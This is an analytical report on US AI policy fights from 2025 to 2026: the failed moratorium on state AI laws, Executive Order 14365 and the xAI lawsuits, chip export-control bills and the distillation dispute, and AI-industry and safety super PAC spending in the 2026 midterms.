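The table separates the opponents' reasons. Its last column is an inference from what each group said it wanted.

| Objection | Who raised it | What might have satisfied them |
|---|---|---|
| States' rights | Republican governors, Greene | Only dropping the ban |
| Child safety | Blackburn, Texas state senator Angela Paxton | A firm exemption for child-protection laws |
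| Religion | Some pastors and writers in Bannon's circle | Limits on AI itself, by any government |
| Distrust of technology companies | Bannon, Hawley, Bernie Sanders, Public Citizen | Strict federal rules that companies did not write |
| Jobs and creative work | Unions, musicians | Federal protection for workers and artists |
| Catastrophic risk | AI safety groups | Binding federal standards for frontier models |

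The Cruz–Blackburn deal was meant to split this alliance by satisfying the groups that cared most about children and artists, but it offered nothing to people who objected to the ban on principle. Greene called the moratorium a violation of states' rights, an objection that still applied after it was cut to five years.

Arguments about states' rights and child safety probably swayed the most Republican votes, since the governors and the Republicans who negotiated over the text relied on them. Cantwell also talked about familiar harms, praising state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. AI safety groups lobbied against the moratorium, but catastrophic risk was not the main public argument against it.

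The religious objection had the least to do with the clause. Joe Allen, a writer who works on Bannon's *War Room*, told Woolf that building a machine greater than the human mind was among the "most blasphemous endeavors." Someone who believes that could accept a federal ban on such machines as readily as a state one. But in June 2025 the only choice was between state laws and no laws, so Allen's allies and the defenders of states' rights both opposed the clause.

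The defeat of the moratorium is the clearest example of a blocking coalition in American AI politics. The groups that opposed it only had to agree to leave existing law in place. Had they needed to write a law together, the governors who endorsed American AI dominance would have had to bargain with Sanders over how to restrain the companies.

The vote settled little about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In March 2026 Blackburn released a 291-page draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would give AI developers a duty of care and let people sue them. The Next Web (2026) reports that it would also preempt state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Blackburn had led the fight to save state AI laws, but she was now prepared to override the ones that AI safety advocates cared about most. This may be consistent with her position in 2025, when she objected that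 Congress would cancel state protections before passing any of its own.

### The case for one national rule

The ban's supporters had a better argument than the vote suggests. A company trains a model once and sells it across the country, so it can't easily make a separate version for each state. A large state with strict rules may therefore determine what people in other states get, even though they can't vote for its legislators. According to S&P Global, two House Republicans argued that New York's RAISE Act made the state a "de facto national regulator."

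Fifty sets of rules would also be hardest on small companies. Suppose that complying with each state's law costs any company $20,000 a year in legal work. Complying with fifty such laws would cost $1 million a year, which is 10% of revenue for a startup that takes in $10 million and 0.01% for a company that takes in $10 billion. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024, according to a count that S&P Global cites.

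Supporters of the ban also argue that any delay helps China. Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for an industry-funded super PAC, accepted that AI raises questions about children, privacy and jobs, but asked whether Americans would rather have the United States or China control the answers. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, quotes this as the industry's broader pitch. Some Democrats also wanted fewer state rules. According to EPIC, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, publicly backed the ten-year moratorium even though his attorney general opposed it.

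The strongest reply is that nobody had proposed a national rule, so the moratorium would have replaced fifty possible sets of AI rules with none. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, agreed that one national standard would be preferable but pointed out that congressional leaders had not yet presented a framework.

The cost argument also depends on which laws are considered. The fifty-state calculation assumes that every state acts, that the laws differ, and that they cover startups. The frontier safety laws that states later passed resemble one another and place most of their duties on very large developers. The argument is stronger against a law like Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, which would have covered companies that use AI in hiring or lending. Supporters of the ban also have not shown that state rules slow American developers enough to matter in competition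 with China, and publishing a safety plan is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing.

People still disagree about whether Congress is more likely to regulate AI if it blocks state laws or leaves them in place. Supporters of preemption can argue that state laws let Congress avoid hard decisions. Opponents can argue that companies facing many state laws have a reason to support a single federal one. The second argument seems stronger, because companies exempt from state rules for ten years would have little reason to ask for federal ones. Cantwell said after the vote that removing the moratorium would help senators work on a national framework.

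The America First Policy Institute defends a narrower version of the case. It wants Congress to set federal standards but distinguish "protections, such as child safety and transparency," from what it calls ideological mandates like Colorado's. This approach would have answered some of the objections in the table, but not those of the governors who wanted to keep their powers.

### The defense bill and the populist right

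In November 2025, less than five months after the Senate vote, Republican leaders looked for another bill to attach the ban to. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new language and that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was involved. They hoped to add it to the defense bill, which Congress passes every year and members don't like to oppose. But unlike the budget bill, the defense bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate.

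During the talks, a draft executive order leaked that would have directed the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025). MultiState suspected that the White House meant the draft as leverage, to persuade members of Congress that preemption would happen regardless and they might as well write it themselves. If so, it failed, since Congress left the moratorium out of the defense bill (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

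By then the populist right was openly opposing the White House on AI. Greene wrote that states must keep the right to regulate AI "and anything else for the benefit of their state." Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies said Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser on it, Sacks, represented "Big Tech." Toscano wanted Trump to listen instead to religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement. Sacks had warned the same week that a "reversal" on AI investment could cause a recession.

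The quarrel grew out of older ones. Trump's nationalist supporters had been fighting his Silicon Valley allies over visas for skilled foreign workers since before the inauguration, and some had attacked the appointment of Sriram Krishnan, who advises on AI under Sacks. Woolf puts Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Cruz on one side of this divide, and Bannon, Greene and Tucker Carlson on the other. AI widened the divide by giving the nationalists more to object to, from lost jobs to what AI might mean for the place of human beings in creation.

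The break with Trump was narrower than it sounded. The governors had endorsed his goals, and Toscano blamed an adviser and appealed to the president to change course. These critics wanted Trump to side with them against the technology companies, and few were ready to campaign against him. Still, their arguments matched public opinion. In an Edelman poll that month, cited by Weigel, 32% of Americans were confident about AI and only 17% wanted more use of it in daily life.

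### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, argues that American companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation" and that state laws create a patchwork of rules, force bias into models and reach beyond state borders. Opponents of the moratorium had defeated it twice by withholding votes in Congress, but the order did not require a congressional vote.

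The order works through federal agencies and White House staff:

- **Lawsuits:** the attorney general must create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **A list of targets:** the Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state laws, including any that force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- **Money:** states on that list lose access to certain federal broadband funds, and agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
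- **Federal rules:** the Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law.
- **A bill:** White House advisers must draft legislation for Congress that preempts conflicting state laws.

The order exempts three kinds of state law from the bill that the advisers would draft: those on child safety, on data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) and on governments' own use of AI. These exemptions address the objection that had hurt the ban most in June. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, although the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

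The threat to broadband money uses the same method as Cruz's June text, but without authorization from Congress. According to Lawfare, the legal theory is that officials may consider a state's AI policy when they judge whether its spending plan serves the public interest. That theory seems strained, because Congress created the program in 2021 to expand internet access, its conditions do not mention AI, and senators had just refused to add an AI condition.

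### What came of the order

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026 (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). The administration's main success came in Colorado, the only state whose law the order had singled out. That law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as mortgages, college admissions and hiring. Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to overturn it, and two weeks later the federal government moved to join the case. The law firm Proskauer believed this was the first time since the order that the government had tried to invalidate a state AI law.

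The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. On April 27 a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement. Colorado's legislators then repealed the law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one, which the governor signed on May 14, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. The new law mostly requires companies to tell people when they use automated systems to make decisions.

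*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from both the federal government and industry. The order was only part of the cause, since legislators were already trying to amend and delay the law before the lawsuit, and Polis had never been an enthusiastic defender of state AI rules. The argument against Colorado's law is also hard to apply to laws like California's SB 53, which do not address discrimination. A challenge to those laws would need a different legal theory, perhaps that forcing companies to disclose information violates free speech.

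The rest of the order moved slowly. The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In the spring, *New BEAD*, a post on the broadband consultant's blog POTs and PANs, complained that officials had still not explained how states could use most of the $21 billion affected by the order. The FTC was also supposed to publish its policy statement by March, but only proposed one in July. It used Colorado's AI law, which the state had repealed two months earlier, as its example of a state law that federal law overrides.

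The FTC's statement may not survive a legal challenge. The Electronic Frontier Foundation told the commission that it cannot preempt state AI laws when Congress has not. EFF (2026) also objected that the policy would have federal officials judge whether an AI's answers were accurate enough, which it considers a violation of free speech. Both objections would apply whichever party controlled the commission.

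States kept legislating on AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, reported that legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the year before, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. It also found no indication that the White House had carried out its threats to sue or withhold money, which is accurate only if joining xAI's lawsuit does not count as carrying out the threat to sue. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois safety law, dismissed the order, saying, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

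The same story reported that legislators had moved away from broad laws on bias and toward narrower ones on chatbots, children and catastrophes. The order may have encouraged this shift, but governors had been rejecting broad bills since 2024. The order's deterrent effect is hard to measure for that reason, and because counts of bills leave out those that legislators were too worried to introduce.

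Minnesota had banned tools that use AI to make nude images of real people, with fines of up to $500,000, and xAI sued to block the ban as a violation of free speech. In August the Justice Department filed a statement in the case. Constantin (2026) notes in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department took no position on whether the judge should suspend the law, but argued that the law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry. The filing is hard to reconcile with the administration's promise to leave consumer protection alone, since few state AI laws have a stronger claim to protect consumers.

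On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI's request to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI nudification while the case continues. MPR News (2026) reported that he called the constitutional issues complex but wrote that the state had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously" against an undisputed harm. An earlier request from xAI had failed on July 31, the day before the law took effect, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

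The White House meanwhile asked Congress again to preempt state AI laws, and Obernolte and Trahan released their three-year draft in June (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Some states prepared to enforce their existing laws. In November 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate harms from AI (StateScoop, 2026, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*).

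## Chip export controls and the alliance with China hawks

In December 2025 congressional leaders left the proposed ban on state AI laws and the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their best AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. By December 2026 three stricter chip bills had made it into the next defense bill. Their supporters include Republicans who want the United States to win an AI race and Democrats who want to rein AI in.

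### Why both groups want the controls

Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialized chips, most of them designed by Nvidia, a California company. Unlike ideas, chips are physical goods that a government can count and stop at a border.

China hawks want to limit the chips that reach China in order to weaken its companies' models and leave its military with less to use. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said "Losing this race is not an option" when he opened a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on December 3, 2026. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing that the country needed to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence." She added that, whatever people thought of regulation, she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American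 AI against the United States. Both speeches are in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

AI safety advocates want the controls partly to gain time. If American models are a year ahead of China's, their developers can spend six months on extra tests and still lead. If the lead is only three months, the same delay puts them behind, and companies and officials will resist it.

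They also want a way to track computing power. A government that knows where the chips are could notice someone assembling enough of them for a dangerous training run. It might one day use the same records to check whether another country was keeping a promise to limit training.

One proposed way to track chips is to measure how long a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals move through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away (200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2). A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai could not pass for one in Singapore, some 3,800 kilometers away. The method does not reveal what the chip is computing or for whom.

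### How the controls work

Since October 2022, companies have needed a license from the Commerce Department to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule also covers chips made in Taiwan with American technology. The department scores each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a license. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, scores about 2,400.

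The Commerce Department can approve chip sales that require an export license. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license even for Nvidia's H20, but by July it had decided to allow sales. That December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The administration still reviews H200 sales case by case. It bars sales of the newer and faster Blackwell chips, but no statute prevents a president from lifting that ban in exchange for concessions.

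Chips also reach China illegally. According to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Huang admitted to Scott that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers. Huang said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

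Other Chinese developers use American chips without smuggling them, by connecting over the internet to chips in countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Scott called this a way around the controls.

### From the GAIN AI Act to the 2026 defense bill

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Warren sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed 77 to 20 in October 2025 as part of its defense bill. Amazon and Microsoft, which compete for scarce chips and would have gotten priority in buying them, supported it. As in the pattern Yandle described, companies with money at stake and senators worried about security backed the same rule. Nvidia had more money at stake on the other side, and it lobbied successfully, with White House backing, to remove the act from the final bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

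Banks introduced another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, on April 30, 2026. Its original cosponsors were three Democrats, Warren, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto, and two Republicans, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a House version by 42 votes to 2 in January. That month the full House passed a separate bill on remote access to chips by 369 votes to 22.

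| Bill | Leading backers | Main provisions | Position on December 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Banks, Warren | Priority for American buyers over China | Dropped from the 2025 defense bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Banks, Warren, four other senators | 18-month ban on Blackwell-class sales to China and other "countries of concern"; 30 days for Congress to block licenses for other advanced chips | In the compromise defense bill |
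| Chip Security Act | Cotton | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | In the compromise defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican | Pressure on allies to stop selling China advanced chipmaking equipment | In the compromise defense bill, after changes |

The compromise would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips, a provision that Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supported.

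The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines, especially those from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Negotiators softened the section on repairs, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban. The company expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

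The July votes on the defense bills do not measure support for chip controls. The House passed its version 216 to 212, mostly along party lines, and Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, attributes the Democratic opposition in both chambers to the war in Iran. The AI OVERWATCH Act was part of the Senate bill by then, so Democrats who supported the act still voted to block the bill.

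Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. He first backed the chip bills on December 3, the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) that a senior House Republican released the compromise text on December 8 and that the House could vote that week. The Senate and the president would still have to approve the bill.

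Shepardson and Freifeld write that the three measures gained momentum after the revelation that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials have accused the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information. The scandal probably helped the bills survive the stage where the GAIN AI Act died. The alliance predates the scandal, since Banks and Warren had been working together since 2025.

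Banks also cited public opinion, saying that over 60% of Americans opposed sending the highest-end chips to China. The Ronald Reagan Institute survey he was quoting found a smaller majority, with 57% in favor of strict limits on such sales and 36% against. His number resembles the 64% who wanted chip trade policy to put preventing a Chinese military advantage first, while 24% preferred to let American firms sell abroad.

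### The case for selling to China

Nvidia and some White House officials argue that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Programmers write AI software for particular chips, and most of them write for Nvidia's. If Chinese companies can't buy those chips, they will buy and write for chips from Chinese makers such as Huawei, and those makers will use the revenue to improve their products. A ban, they argue, would slow China for a few years, but after that the United States could no longer hold back Chinese industry by withholding chips.

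This is a serious argument about the long run, but China may not let itself depend on American chips. In 2025 its regulators urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 even though Washington was willing to license it. Nvidia has since told investors to expect no revenue from China, though its sales of less advanced chips there still brought in $2.4 billion last quarter. The argument is also in tension with Nvidia's claim that the Chinese military is unlikely to depend on American technology. If both are true, selling chips would give Washington little influence over the military, the part of China that hawks fear most.

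The case is stronger for sales to other countries. Leicht argues that permissive exports let the rest of the world share in AI-driven growth and stop China from winning by supplying everyone else. A rule that makes American chips harder to buy in Malaysia or the Gulf could send those customers to Huawei. The tracking and remote-access provisions carry this risk because they affect buyers who have nothing to do with China. Nvidia has nevertheless begun tracking on its own, saying in late November that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where its processors are.

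*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions. Some conservatives agreed with the companies. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that the defense bill should protect American technology without harming the chip industry. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

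At the hearing, Huang appeared to support Banks's legislation. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose the earlier bill, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" In an interview for PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026), Banks accused Huang of dismissing warnings about national security.

In late 2025, Leicht warned safety advocates that forcing David Sacks and his allies out of the White House might not restore the controls, because Nvidia could already influence the president without them. Events in 2026 support that view. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump called Huang twice during Huang's brief absence as chief executive, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Congress was a better place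 for the alliance to work, since Banks and Warren could attach their bill to one that passes every year.

### The distillation dispute

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using "industrial-scale" distillation to obtain the abilities of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which costs much less than developing the same abilities independently.

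Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) cites an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

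If Chinese models nearly match American ones after four years of export controls, the controls may have failed. The official's version, that China caught up mainly by copying, lets the hawks argue that the controls worked but Washington failed to prevent the copying. No published estimate settles how much failed controls and copying each contributed.

The accusation also helps American AI companies, whether or not it is true, because it turns a commercial complaint about customers who build rival products into a matter of national security. Distillation is a problem for anyone who relies on chip controls alone, since a developer can copy a model's answers through an ordinary online account. However, the developer still needs chips to train the new model and serve its users.

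### Where the alliance breaks

China hawks and safety advocates can work together on limiting what China may buy, but their alliance comes under strain over what American companies should do with their lead. Hawks want the companies to extend it, while safety advocates want them to use some of it for testing or a pause. The three bills regulate sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment but impose no duties on American model developers, so safety advocates may gain time without any assurance that developers will use it to act more cautiously.

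Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has tried to combine the two aims. He said he would be open to a pause in advanced AI development if it was verifiable and "truly global," which for him includes China, but he thought this unlikely. Until then, he wants democracies to "pace the frontier" with strong regulation, as he has proposed in an essay. To make that safe, he would control chip exports, crack down on distillation and tighten security at AI laboratories. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes him as saying the purpose is to "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies."

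Amodei's plan to combine chip export controls with domestic AI rules gives hawks the controls they want and safety advocates a reason to support them. Some Democrats have taken a similar position, including Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, who has called for both an AI pause and a chip ban. Their critics say a pause would make the United States less competitive against China, an objection that tighter controls partly answer. Amodei's plan works only if the controls hold China back and Congress also passes the domestic rules, but hawks who get effective controls have no need to help pass those rules.

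*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the language of a race with China has become a general argument against regulation, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." Under this argument, no rule that slows American developers is worth having, because every month of speed adds more to national security than any safety rule can. Supporters of the ban on state AI laws relied on it, and OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030."

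Abiri accepts national security as the goal but disputes three premises of the argument that deregulation serves it. The first is that speed produces a lasting lead. He replies that AI abilities spread too fast for that, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows innovation. He argues that clear rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and compares them to environmental standards that encouraged the growth of Tesla and BYD. The third is that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He argues that it instead exposes the country first to machine-made disinformation, then to bioweapons that more people can build, and finally to systems nobody can control.

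His third argument is the strongest, because a dangerous American model would endanger Americans no matter how far behind China was. The second is weaker. Emission rules created demand for electric cars, but delaying an AI model's release doesn't create similar demand for another product. The first is a problem for safety advocates as well as hawks, because if leads disappear within months, chip controls can't provide much time for caution. Amodei has to answer that a lead in chips lasts longer than a lead in software. That is plausible, since a rival can copy a model's answers in weeks but needs years to build a chip factory. The MATCH Act matters to this argument because it covers the equipment for such factories.

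Talk of an AI race with China has not blocked all regulation, since export controls are strict rules on some of the richest companies in the country. But these controls restrict sales to a rival and do not limit the speed of American AI development. If a safety group campaigns for chip controls by talking about victory over China, it may win the controls, but opponents may then use the same argument against a testing requirement.

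If the main danger is loss of control, the United States also needs China's agreement, because if only one country pauses, the other can still build the dangerous system. China hawks see such an agreement as surrender or a trick, and Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who are allies against superintelligence, disagree about it too. China would probably ask for something in return, most obviously access to chips. When Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Democratic senators including Chuck Schumer and Warren pressed the president on export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). If the defense bill becomes law in December, Trump would need new legislation to offer China Blackwell chips before about June 2028.

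Chip tracking would be useful for either export controls or a pause in AI development, but the Chip Security Act only covers chips that leave the United States. To verify a pause, inspectors would also have to enter Chinese data centers and count the chips that China makes for itself, and Congress cannot require that.

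## Super PACs and the 2026 midterm elections

Both sides of the AI debate spent money to influence the November 2026 congressional elections, whose winners will write the next bills on chips, state laws and frontier models. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That was about 2% of the $3.69 billion that all outside groups reported spending on House and Senate races, according to *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (Semblen, 2026). More than a quarter of the AI super PACs' spending went to a single Democratic primary in Manhattan.

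### The two networks

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025, weeks after the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. It supports a single federal framework that would override stricter state rules. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports, based on Federal Election Commission filings, that the group had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz, and the firm's two founders.

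Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, which also gets large donations from Andreessen Horowitz, according to *Big tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections* (Duong, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as amassing a huge fund, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving money to allies in both parties. When the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that he was leaving "thanks to our efforts," according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). A network with that reputation may not need to spend much, because politicians will avoid provoking it.

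Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First a few months later as a counterweight. It supports stronger safeguards and chip export controls and opposes preemption. Its parent organization, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. In June it said it had raised $80 million, which its organizers attributed to a backlash against the other network's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

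Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million on the condition that none of it pays for election campaigning. The gift can still increase funding for super PACs, because a nonprofit that covers its lobbying with Anthropic's money can send them more of its other money. Citation Needed's *Public First* also lists direct donations of $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about $2.2 million from five other employees.

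Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. The table's counts come from that tracker and from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Total spent on races for Congress | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
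| In support of Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| In support of Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Against Democrats | $8.2 million | None |
| Against Republicans | None | $0.8 million |

The Public First figures cover spending through late October. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), which covers spending through December 1, shows about $2.5 million more from the Democratic arm, mostly for the same Manhattan candidate.

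Both networks hid some of their donors or spending. Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, $15.4 million of it from Public First Action, so voters could not learn who had paid for most of its advertisements. Leading the Future named its main donors but routed more than $30 million of its spending through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, that keeps its donors secret.

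### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many of the advertisements never mentioned AI. Leading the Future funded both Think Big and American Mission. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA," while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior." Public First's two arms also used opposite messages about Trump in Texas, where they supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred.

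The super PACs' names did not reveal their links to AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted at least seven Texas candidates who had together received more than $2.8 million from AI-linked groups with names like Defending Our Values. American Mission spent about $372,000 of that airing its advertisement for Gober, who won his nomination.

Leading the Future and Public First probably avoided the subject of AI mainly because voters care more about other things. Few people choose between two Republicans based on how Congress should treat state AI laws, but many consider which one is more loyal to Trump. Leading the Future had a further reason to avoid the subject, since polls found distrust of AI in both parties. That reason doesn't apply to Public First, because its demand for safeguards is popular.

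The drawback of running advertisements about Trump is that candidates who win this way have no mandate to act on AI, and the network can only hope that they remember its support.

### New York's 12th district

The Manhattan primary was different because it was openly about AI. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, was running for an open, safely Democratic House seat, so the June primary would effectively decide the winner. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him. He was the only candidate Leading the Future spent money to defeat.

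Public First spent $13.2 million to support him. Sledge adds the two figures to get $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Other super PACs that favor strict AI rules joined in, and a press article that Encode AI reposted puts the total for Bores at more than $18 million. (Encode AI is the youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice.)

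Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Leading the Future had spent $8 million, but the winner agreed with Bores about much of what the group disliked. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails."

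Encode AI's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, argues that the attack backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." Bores said the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue. The day before the vote, Piper (2026) concluded in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the crypto playbook does not work for AI.

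It is hard to tell how much of Bores's rise came from anger at his attackers, because he also had $18 million of advertising on his side, and most serious candidates become better known as a primary approaches. Calvin could plausibly reply that much of this money came in only because of the attack, but in that case the advertisements it bought may have helped Bores more than the backlash among voters did.

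Others think the money changed little. Lasher had been the favorite, and he received $10 million in help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, according to Fortune (2026). With Bloomberg's money added to the $8 million from Think Big, the two sides spent about the same amount. Lasher's win is therefore what one would expect if the spending had canceled out.

Leading the Future could still have gained something if the fight had frightened other politicians, but Calvin thinks it failed at that too. He says the group went into the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and came out diminished. Leicht, however, reports in *The Flood* that congressional leaders have been encouraging members not to take any stand on AI, and that some candidates refuse to discuss it. This silence helps companies that want no new rules, but it is less useful to Leading the Future, which needs Congress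 to pass a law overriding state laws.

### The general election

After the primaries, Leading the Future mostly avoided close races. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan.

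The network spent heavily on only one close race, in South Carolina, where it put a total of $5.2 million into supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Nearly half came from Building the Future, a new committee the network set up in the fall to help candidates who favor data centers. Graham was the only candidate the committee spent money on, according to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026). Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

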